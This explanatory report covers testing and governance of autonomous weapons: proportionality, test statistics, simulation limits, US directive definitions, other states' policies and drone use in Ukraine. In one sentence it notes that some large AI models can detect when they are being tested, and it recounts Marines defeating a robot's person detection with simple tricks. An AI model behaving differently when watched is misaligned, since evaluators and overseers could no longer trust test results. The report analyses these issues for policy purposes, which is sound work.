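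But the law may not allow this averaging. If everything a weapon does after activation is one attack, a commander can perhaps weigh the wrong strikes against the launchers destroyed. If each engagement is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, a strike on an excavator has no military advantage to set against the harm.

### Human performance, other weapons or an absolute limit?

People can disagree about what to compare a weapon's expected errors with, even once those errors are worked out. One option is human performance, since it seems perverse to forbid a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces. This argument fits naturally with one reading of the law that Boulanin and colleagues describe, in which the law regulates effects and armies may use any combination of people and machines if the effects are lawful. They contrast it with a reading in which the law also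 requires people to make certain judgements. On the second reading, a low error rate can't make up for the lack of a judgement that the law requires a person to make.

Comparing machines with humans also has practical problems. It isn't obvious whether the human should be a tired pilot at night or a rested crew studying live video. Error rates per vehicle can also mislead, because machines may inspect far more vehicles. Suppose that in a week a pilot inspects 50 lookalikes and mistakes 2% of them for launchers, while the hunters inspect 1,000 and mistake 1%. The expected number of wrong strikes is one for the pilot and ten for the hunters, even though the hunters have half the error rate.

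A second option is to compare the weapon with others that the army could use. This has a firmer basis in law, since attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, and *Amended Protocol II* lists the availability of alternatives among the factors to consider when using mines. The standard would tighten as better weapons became available, and a well-equipped army would face a higher standard than a poor one. Using the hunter might be lawful this year but not next year, once the army has a munition that lets an operator confirm each target.

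In the Martić appeal, however, the judges held that it was irrelevant whether his forces had another rocket system or whether other armies used weapons like the Orkan. An army therefore can't justify firing a weapon in a place where it can't hit specific targets by arguing that it had nothing better or that other armies do the same.

The third option is an absolute limit. The ICRC comes close to this when it holds that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. Taken literally, this would rule out any foreseeable strike on a civilian excavator, however rare, and few weapons could meet that standard outside an empty area. A numerical limit like the one for mines would be less strict and easier to check. But that limit works because whether a mine's self-destruct mechanism fails depends mostly on the mine, while the harm from a false-alarm rate depends on how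 many lookalikes are nearby. A single limit of, say, 0.1% would be too lax near a city and needlessly strict in a desert. A limit on the expected number of wrong strikes per mission would make more sense, though commanders would have to estimate the number of lookalikes each time.

An absolute limit on error and a comparison with other weapons can both apply. If the hunter near the city would hit about as many civilian vehicles as launchers, a commander who has a more discriminating munition should use that instead, where feasible. If none is available, the commander still has to decide whether the hunter is accurate enough to use there at all.

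## What can testing show about an autonomous weapon?

A statement such as "the hunter accepts 1% of civilian lookalikes" is only as reliable as the tests that produced it. The reviewing lawyer and the commander rely on such figures, usually without having seen the tests. Engineers can choose the weather, the targets and the number of flights, but their tests can cover only a sample of the situations the weapon will encounter in war. The most serious errors may be too rare to appear in that sample.

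### Verification, validation and the stages of testing

Verification checks that a weapon matches its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the task. For the air-defence hunter, verification includes confirming that the timer disarms the munition after two hours. Validation includes testing whether a launcher-like shape and a warm engine are enough to identify launchers on the farmland where the army expects to fight. Validation should also reveal that the specification lacks a rule about snow, which verification would miss.

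Engineers carry out developmental testing on components and prototypes under controlled conditions so that they can trace a fault to its cause. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the finished weapon in conditions close to combat, often against other troops playing the enemy.

| Check | Question | Problem it could catch in the hunter | Problem it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Does the weapon match its specification? | A timer that runs for three hours | The missing rule about snow |
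| Validation | Does the specification suit the task? | A profile that also fits excavators | A badly made sensor in a later batch |
| Developmental testing | What fails, and why? | A classifier that fails in low sun | A display that confuses tired operators |
| Operational testing | Can real crews get the intended result against an active enemy? | Operators who cancel too late | An error that occurs once in 1,000 flights |

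Verification is therefore the main way to catch malfunctions before a war, and validation the main way to catch specification errors.

Machine learning makes intended behaviour and malfunction harder to separate. Engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts a classifier until it sorts them well, so nobody writes down which features identify a launcher. The written specification may contain little more than a vehicle type and a maximum error rate. Engineers check the error rate on pictures that they kept out of the training set. If all the pictures came from the same summer flights, the classifier can meet its specification and still be useless in October, because the pictures didn't represent the conditions it would have to work in.

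### How much can a clean run of tests prove?

Suppose a weapon passes *n* tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A weapon that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below about 0.1%. These figures are upper limits, and the actual rate may be lower or even zero.

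A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*. For 300 trials the bound is then 1.6%, and engineers would need more than 470 trials to bring it back to 1%.

Showing that a failure is rare takes many tests. To support the false-alarm rate of one in 20,000 that the hunter needed near the city, engineers would have to show it 60,000 lookalikes without a mistake. To show that a guidance fault occurs on fewer than one flight in 1,000, they would need 3,000 flights without one, which would take 300 days at ten flights a day.

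Missile engineers combine a few dozen flights with bench tests, which can run a timer a million times, and with their knowledge of how metal fatigues and circuits fail. For the timer, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate from flights alone is therefore much too pessimistic. This approach works less well for a learned classifier, because no comparable theory predicts which scenes it will misclassify.

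### Why the bound is often too optimistic

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the hunter makes 30 test flights and inspects 100 lookalikes on each without error, counting every inspection as a trial gives 3,000 trials and a bound of 0.1%. But all the inspections on one flight share the same light, weather and camera unit. If they all succeed or fail together, there have been only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10%. The correct bound will usually lie between these two. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.1 between inspections on the same flight makes the 3,000 inspections worth about 275 independent ones, which puts the bound back at 1%.

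Tests also have to resemble combat conditions. If 10% of the situations in combat are of a kind that never came up in testing, a weapon could pass 3,000 trials without a failure and still fail in all of those situations, for an overall failure rate of about 10%. Engineers can test each set of conditions separately, but then each set gets fewer trials. If they divide 3,000 trials equally among the eight combinations of speed, terrain and weather for Buchan's armed ground vehicle, each combination gets 375, and 375 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below about 0.8%, but not below 0.1%.

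Software updates cause a different problem, because a test without errors is evidence only about the version tested. Repeating the old tests on a new version helps, but small changes in the error rate are hard to detect. If retraining raises the hunter's error rate on excavators from 2% to 3%, engineers who show each version 300 excavators should expect about six errors from the old one and nine from the new one, a difference that could easily be luck. They would need to show each version roughly 3,800 excavators for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This makes it hard for a reviewer to tell whether a change is material.

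Test results can also mislead when engineers choose the best of many versions. If they train 20 classifiers that each have a true error rate of 1%, and test each on 300 fresh scenes, there is a 63% chance that at least one will make no errors. If they report only that one, the lawyer will see 300 trials without an error and nothing about the other 19 classifiers.

Enemy adaptation is the hardest problem to quantify. The formula treats test scenes as random draws from the scenes the weapon will meet, but an enemy searches for the scene that works best against it. *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre's 2023 book about military AI, gives an example from a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people while US Marines walked around it. On the seventh day they parked it in a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to reach it from a distance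 without being noticed. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree.

The result is convincing even though there were only eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, eight successes out of eight would support a success rate of at least 69%, by the same reasoning as before. The Marines may well have shared ideas, so that figure is only a rough guide. Still, the engineers had learned that ordinary people could beat the system within a day, which more days of Marines walking about normally would never have revealed. The robot only had to detect people, not attack them, but if engineers gave the hunter a rule to abort whenever it detected a person, this kind of detection failure could get someone killed.

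Some large AI models can now detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour on a test range would be weaker evidence of how a weapon built on such a model would behave in use.

### What simulation adds

An army that cannot afford 3,000 flights can simulate a million overnight. Simulation can test rare combinations, such as a lost radio link, a strong crosswind and a launcher just outside the boundary, all in the last ten seconds of the search. It also lets engineers repeat a failure exactly and try out a fix. A simulator may be very accurate for the hunter's timer, navigation and boundary rules, which depend on well-understood physics and ordinary code. It is less reliable for the camera, because the classifier may respond to details of mud, glare or camouflage netting that the simulator renders wrongly. It is even less reliable for enemy tricks such as the cardboard box, because a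 programmer has to think of a trick before the simulator can include it.

Engineers therefore have to validate the simulator too, typically by recreating real flights in it and comparing the outcomes. If they do this for 100 flights and the outcomes match every time, the 3/*n* rule implies that the simulator could still be wrong on up to 3% of flights. A million simulated flights without a failure would show that the hunter almost never fails in the simulator, but on this evidence it could still fail on 3% of real flights. If the hunter didn't fail on any of the 100 real flights, those flights already supported a 3% bound without any simulation.

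This calculation is pessimistic, because engineers can also validate a simulator piece by piece and may have good physical reasons to trust it beyond the 100 flights. But it shows why simulation is better at finding faults than at proving their absence. Engineers can try to reproduce a simulated failure on the range, but a weapon that succeeds in simulation may still fail because of something the simulator leaves out.

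The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon and the armed services revise their test policies to require more iterative testing, including with digital twins, which are virtual copies of a weapon that engineers keep up to date with data from the real one. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the GAO report's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five and disagreed with one.

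### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The US Department of Defense now claims less for testing than it did in 2012. That year's version of Directive 3000.09 said that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that autonomous weapons function as anticipated, while the 2023 version says that these measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

The new phrase is more accurate, since no finite number of tests can ensure anything about the next flight. But a tester needs an acceptable failure rate and a level of confidence to know what counts as sufficient, and the directive contains neither. It links the standard to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that might hit a bus needs stronger evidence than one that might hit a buoy. It also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing research priorities that include minimum thresholds of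 risk and reliability. The change in wording is also incomplete, since Section 3, which contains the detailed test rules, still opens with "to ensure".

Section 3 applies however the department buys the weapon. Testers must put the weapon through realistic developmental and operational tests against "adaptive adversaries", and the 2023 policy adds that those adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Under this wording, testers must include decoys and jamming but can leave out tricks that no enemy could manage. They must also look for emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated and repeatedly test the weapon's resistance to cyberattack.

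For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that the AI meets its design requirements for robustness and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. If a weapon needs senior approval, officials must verify before fielding that this reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in service. The requirement is sensible because tests will miss some errors. But an army that can retrain a classifier in a day also needs to be able to retest it in about a day. Otherwise, it will have to either keep using a classifier with a known error or field a replacement it hasn't tested.

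The rules on later changes depend on the system's operating state, meaning what it is doing at a given moment. The hunter's states might include searching, diving, aborting and landing. Suppose an update allows it to resume searching after an operator cancels a dive. The update adds a path from aborting back to searching without adding a new state, and a minute later the munition might dive on the vehicle the operator has just spared. Under both versions of the directive, new paths between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

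The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required software regression tests, which repeat earlier checks after a change, and further testing of every new or revised operating state. Under the 2023 version, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), decides what testing of new states is "appropriate and tailored". This is more flexible, and probably necessary for software that changes every month, but it relies more on the office's judgement. DOT&E also approves the operational test plans of major programmes, sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding, and helps the armed services work out when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for more tests. A Pentagon manual of December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, is devoted to operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

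### The cuts to the American test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order also ended the office's contractor support by 3 June, though the director could ask for more money after 60 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025).

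GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126. The part of the office responsible for land and expeditionary warfare shrank from 19 posts to four, and had regained only one by January. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025.

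Not all of that fall reflects lost scrutiny. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and that the office decided others no longer needed oversight. But staff told the auditors that they now covered more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This gap matters for autonomous weapons because jamming and false signals are among the easiest ways for an enemy to push one outside its tested conditions. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it identified no case of this.

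The Pentagon defended the reorganisation by saying that it removed duplication and returned DOT&E to its legal role as an oversight body. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, and the directive still obliges them to test rigorously with or without DOT&E oversight. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations. The risk is that a service that badly wants a weapon will be the only judge of its test results, and it is less likely than an outside reviewer to ask what happened to the other 19 classifiers.

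Some weapons may avoid this outside check altogether. The Pentagon's faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). An autonomous weapon bought this way would still have to meet Section 3, but the law doesn't clearly require DOT&E to check that it does. GAO raised the question of whether Congress should add these programmes to the mandate, but did not formally recommend it. Congress also told DOT&E to report on how the reorganisation affected its testing, and that report was overdue by May 2026. In June, DOT&E was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload, according to GAO (2026).

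### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance updated in January 2026, defines testing more broadly, as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform, used "to understand, improve, and assure" that they are safe and fit for purpose. The evidence should show how equipment performs in "operationally-representative conditions". A separate 2024 directive, JSP 936, covers the safe and responsible use of AI across British defence, including in weapons.

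"Fit for purpose" is a validation standard, because a munition can meet its specification and still be unfit for the war an army is fighting. Unlike the American directive, the British definition doesn't mention an adaptive enemy, but conditions that left out the enemy would hardly represent operations.

Under a principle that the US Department of Defense includes in the directive, each AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses, and its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses must be tested throughout its life. One of NATO's 2021 principles for the military use of AI makes nearly the same commitment but refers to robustness instead of effectiveness. Both principles tie test results to a defined use, but neither sets an acceptable failure rate.

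### Realistic, variable or representative?

The expert group in Geneva had a similar discussion about which tests a future agreement should call for. Its December 2025 draft recommended testing and evaluation with "realistic simulations". In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots cautioned against relying on such simulations. By 2 September, the chair had removed "realistic" and also "variable", which had described the environments in which states should test.

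According to the United Nations transcript, Australia wanted the word "realistic" restored because realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement. Mexico agreed, and argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat, given the cognitive limits of these systems and the risk of algorithmic bias. Ukraine called evaluation in realistic simulations pivotal and said the simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, but it strongly supported the existing text. Britain doubted that simulation was always necessary, since other methods might establish a weapon's performance, and proposed "including, when necessary, within simulations". Spain would have accepted just "conducting testing and evaluation".

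Utrecht University and APILS were more worried about the loss of "variable". They feared that the shorter clause would let states test in a narrow range of environments unlike those where they would use the weapon. They suggested restoring the word or replacing it with "representative and anticipated", and treating simulation as one possible method rather than the purpose of the clause. Mexico was also willing to accept a reference to representativeness, which it associated with an ICRC proposal. Singapore and Panama supported the ICRC's version of the clause.

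Realistic, variable and representative testing would require different programmes. A thousand accurate recreations of a clear summer morning are realistic but not variable. Equal numbers of tests in desert, jungle and Arctic are variable, but they don't represent a war on European farmland. To estimate how often the hunter will fail in that war, engineers need representative scenes, in roughly the proportions that the army will encounter. To find faults, they may do better with an unrepresentative set full of snow, low sun and odd vehicles. A good programme would do both and keep the results separate, because the failure rate in deliberately difficult scenes is a poor guide to the failure rate on an average flight.

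When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, the summary of changes in the United Nations transcript did not mention simulations or test environments. The final report, which the group adopted the next day, would show which adjectives were kept. The drafts debated that week listed testing among the measures that states "should" take, so even with the strictest adjective, the clause would have been a recommendation and set no minimum number of trials.

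## How do states define failure and acceptable use?

Tests can show how often a weapon does something, but someone has to decide whether that counts as a failure. The United States has published detailed definitions and an approval procedure. China and France have mainly described the kinds of autonomous weapon they reject, while Britain and Australia focus on how people keep control from design to use. Ukraine and Russia have extensive recent battlefield experience with partly autonomous weapons but have published very little about how they judge them.

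### The American definitions

The Department of Defense defines a failure in the glossary of Directive 3000.09 as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Malfunction is only one of the possible causes it lists, which also include coding errors, human error, lost communications, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The original 2012 directive had a similar list, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time.

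"Intended or designed" most naturally means that a weapon fails if it misses either standard. If the air-defence hunter destroys a farmer's truck because its designers wrote a bad target profile, it has performed as designed but not as intended, so a specification error also counts as a failure. The word "perceived" covers cases where the weapon works but its crew believes it doesn't, for example because a display has frozen. The mistake can cause harm if the crew launches a second munition to replace the first.

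Such a broad definition of failure is useful to engineers, because a contractor can't dismiss a strike on a decoy as the enemy's doing. It is less useful to investigators, because "the system failed" could refer to a broken sensor, a tired operator or a clever enemy, and each would call for a different remedy.

The definition also allows some failure. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not reducing risk as far as possible, which an army could do by never firing. This is sensible, but here too the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

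An unintended engagement occurs when a weapon strikes people or property that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American military operations. It includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Collateral damage within those limits doesn't count as an unintended engagement, even though nobody wanted it.

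Whether an engagement is unintended depends on what people meant to strike, not on the weapon's specification. For example, a weapon that hunts launchers may mistake 2% of excavators for them, and its designers, reviewer and commander may all know this. A strike on an excavator is still an unintended engagement, because expecting a result is different from intending it.

The definition leaves two gaps. It refers to "commanders or operators" but doesn't settle whose intention prevails when they differ, as when an operator deliberately attacks a house that the commander never meant to hit. It also doesn't settle how broadly to describe the intended targets. If the hunter destroys an enemy howitzer, it has hit something outside the commander's order, but enemy howitzers are surely among the targets of the wider operation.

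| Event | Malfunction? | Failure under the directive? | Unintended engagement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The heat sensor breaks and the hunter lands without attacking | Yes | Yes | No |
| The heat sensor breaks and the hunter attacks a tractor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The hunter attacks an excavator that the enemy has disguised as a launcher | No | Yes | Yes |
| The hunter attacks an ordinary excavator, within its known error rate | No | Probably, because it did not perform as intended | Yes |
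| The hunter attacks an enemy howitzer | No | Probably | Unclear |
| The hunter destroys a launcher beside a full market, and the commander had accepted the deaths | No | No | Probably, if the deaths exceed what the law allows |

In the last case, the weapon worked and the commander got the expected result, yet the engagement may count as "unintended" because the deaths were excessive. Anyone who reads that word in an official statement could easily take it to mean an accident.

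### Which American weapons need senior approval?

The directive determines which weapons need an extra review. Three senior officials must approve those weapons twice. According to Lawfare, many people inside and outside the Pentagon wrongly believe that the directive bans certain weapons.

The first approval comes before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and the test plans. Among other things, they must verify that the design and its intended use account for risks to non-targets. They also need a preliminary legal review.

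The second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research official. By then the officials should have test results, a completed legal review and a working system for monitoring changes in use. They also need a demonstration that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

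"Fielding" covers any operational use, including the use of prototypes, but not tests, exercises or experiments. An armed service therefore needs the second approval before using a weapon in war, even if it calls the weapon a prototype.

The directive has four exemptions. Two cover operator-supervised weapons that fire only at equipment. One of these is for weapons that protect crewed vehicles and occupied bases from sudden or massed attacks, and the other is for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The third exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some jammers. The fourth covers semi-autonomous weapons. The directive does not apply to mines.

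Commanders must not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval from the three senior officials. For example, a close-in gun on a barracks roof can shoot down rockets under the exemption for bases. If an officer sets it to fire automatically at lorries on a nearby road, that use needs approval, even if nobody has changed the gun's software.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the most important. A weapon qualifies if its users intend it to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but all tanks of one model are not. The hunter searches for any vehicle of one type, so it doesn't qualify.

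A weapon's classification depends more on its intended use than on its abilities. For example, a missile that locks on to a target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if its crew relies on tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) highlights weapons that could act fully autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous by doctrine alone. If one of these hits a vehicle that no operator selected, investigators have to examine the tactics as well as the seeker, because the weapon's semi-autonomous classification depended on those tactics.

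It isn't clear how often the senior review happens. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. That could mean no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or that officials had waived the review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked whether the department had approved any autonomous weapons under the revised policy, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific systems. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department was still saying little.

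Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the defense secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice would give the reasons for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. Congress would then at least know how many waivers there were, although the notices might be secret.

### The order to rewrite the directive

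The directive's January 2023 definitions may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual revision could help the rules keep up with the technology, but two identical weapons approved a year apart might have had to meet different standards. Investigators would therefore need to know which version of the directive applied to each.

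The memorandum requires AI adopted by national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Reliability has its usual engineering meaning. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is hard to achieve with a munition that has lost its radio link, unless a timer or an automatic abort counts as corrective action.

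"Robustness" is the most awkward of the four for weapons. It means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The hunter should still reject excavators in unexpected snow, but if it also keeps attacking launchers there, it is maintaining its performance in conditions the reviewer has ruled out. The 2023 directive requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input when it can't complete an engagement within its limits, and a revision that emphasized robustness more could weaken that rule.

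Senator Ruben Gallego was worried about the speed of the change. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and warned that foreign adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Such an incident would be a failure under the existing glossary, which lists enemy action among the causes.

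Congress might put some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would codify the existing review process, according to Liang. It would also require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be particularly useful because a near miss, such as a dive on a bus that an operator cancels in time, leaves no victims and might otherwise go unrecorded. The House committee's version was less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

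### What would the Autonomous Warfare Command change?

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up a component command.

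According to a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to discuss the Autonomous Warfare Command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) explains in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

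These changes may affect who asks for approval, but they don't change the definition of failure or remove the senior review. Under the 2023 directive, the armed services generally develop weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders use them within the approved limits. The new command is supposed to have "service-like authorities" and to build uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. If it also uses them in combat, the same organisation will want the weapon, describe its intended use and judge in the field whether it stayed within that use. This wouldn't be entirely new, because the directive already gives Special Operations Command the duties of a developer, but the new command would probably handle many more autonomous weapons.

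### China and France draw a line around the weapon

In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva expert group, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It listed five features of the unacceptable kind:

- a payload sufficient to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no means of termination once the weapon has started
- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions and targets
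- evolution, in which the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations

If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, almost no weapon will. An army could avoid the category by adding an off switch, and few armies would want a weapon that killed indiscriminately and that they couldn't stop. If one feature were enough, the first would make every lethal autonomous weapon unacceptable, which can't be what China meant. The paper's wording better fits the reading that requires all five.

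China says acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. The weapons must comply with IHL, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The hunter doesn't meet this standard once its radio link fails, because nobody can suspend it. But it doesn't fit China's definition of an unacceptable weapon either, because it disarms itself after two hours, looks for one type of vehicle and doesn't learn.

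China's fifth feature, evolution, depends on what people expected the weapon to become, whereas the American standard depends on whom the commander or operator intended to attack. A weapon could pass one test and fail the other. For example, software that learns in flight might start to recognise launchers under camouflage nets, which its makers thought impossible, and destroy one. The commander would have wanted that strike, but the weapon's abilities would have grown beyond expectations. China's paper does not specify whose expectations count, though an engineer may have anticipated a change that would surprise the commander.

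France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons but may still use partially autonomous ones. The French defence ministry's ethics committee explained the difference in 2021. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own rules of operation, especially those on engaging targets, beyond the framework that people had given it, and could act without military command assessing the situation. Commanders may let a partially autonomous weapon's software identify, classify and engage targets, but only within limits they have set.

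The same weapon can therefore be classified differently in France and the United States. The hunter is an autonomous weapon under the American directive but would be only partially autonomous in France, because it can't alter its target profile or search area. A French minister could truthfully say that France has no fully autonomous weapons even if its forces were using hunters.

Under the French distinction, it also matters why a weapon leaves its limits. If a corrupted map sends the hunter outside its square, the hunter has malfunctioned but is still a partially autonomous weapon. If its software can decide that a larger square would be more productive, the problem lies in the design, and the weapon may belong to the type that France has renounced. Investigators could not tell which had happened from the flight path alone and would have to examine the software, or at least its logs.

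### Britain and Australia spread control over the weapon's life

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher level intent and direction" and whose individual actions may not be predictable. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, published a criticism of this definition because it seems to require something close to general AI. Few weapons could meet that standard, and the hunter doesn't, since it understands nothing about why the commander wants the launcher gone. The definition also treated unpredictability as normal, so an unforeseen action would not in itself have been a sign of failure.

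British policy has since moved away from defining autonomous weapons. A 2022 policy on AI in defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can exercise control by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operational parameters in advance. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but it declined.

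The British approach can be defended, because a definition based on today's technology may soon be obsolete and an enemy won't feel bound by it. The drawback is that outsiders have little to judge a strike against. If the hunter destroys an excavator two hours after anyone last intervened, the ministry can say that the search area and the timer amounted to appropriate involvement in open country. Critics can dispute this, and the policy has no threshold that would settle the matter.

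In a 2019 paper for the Geneva group, Australia described in more detail where control takes place. Its "system of control" runs from the legal framework and design, through testing, legal review, training and targeting rules, to the evaluation of an attack afterwards. Because control is spread across these stages, the person who activates the weapon doesn't have to work out again everything that testers and lawyers learned.

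A chain of checks can be very effective if the checks are independent. Suppose each of four independent checks misses 30% of a certain kind of mistake. Together they will miss less than 1% (0.3⁴). But if the designer, tester, lawyer and commander all rely on the same misleading summer photographs, a mistake that gets past one of them will probably get past the others, and together they could miss close to 30%. The Australian approach therefore works best if people at each stage can look for their own evidence.

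Neither policy implies that a bad strike must be the fault of either the operator or the machine. The lack of a rule about snow may have gone unnoticed in design, testing and review before the weapon was used in battle, and Australia regards each of those stages as an opportunity to exercise control.

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Many attack drones in Ukraine rely on a pilot who watches live video. As the drone descends towards its target, jamming or the terrain often breaks the radio link. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone through the last part of its flight.

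Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs on average about seven drones per hit without the software and 1.3 with it. This helps explain why both sides want the software, even if it sometimes goes wrong.

Under the American definitions these drones are semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target. The American definition of failure is broad enough to include a drone that jamming causes to crash in an empty field, so on Bondar's figures most flights without terminal guidance failed. Hardly any of those failures would have been unintended engagements.

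A worse error can occur after the pilot marks the target. Suppose the marked armoured vehicle passes a civilian van of similar colour, and the tracking software switches to the van. The pilot's intention is unusually easy to establish, because the last video before the link broke shows which vehicle the pilot marked. For a weapon such as the hunter, the only comparable record of intention is a description of a vehicle type and a square on a map.

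The evidence that drones in this war choose their own targets is weaker. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets using an onboard computer. Ukraine had examined captured or wrecked V2Us, and such examinations can reveal a powerful processor and sometimes software. But Ukrainian intelligence has reasons to emphasise the threat, and the drone's ability to select targets does not show how often Russian crews let it do so.

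Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, so they must review new weapons. Neither appears to have published a legal review of these drones, or operating limits on area, time or civilian presence. Ukraine's defence ministry approves drone models for military use through a process it calls codification, but this is mainly a technical and supply procedure. Units may well have sensible local rules, but unless approved uses are published, outsiders can compare a strike only with the law and perhaps with the pilot's video.

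### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, argued over acceptable use. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

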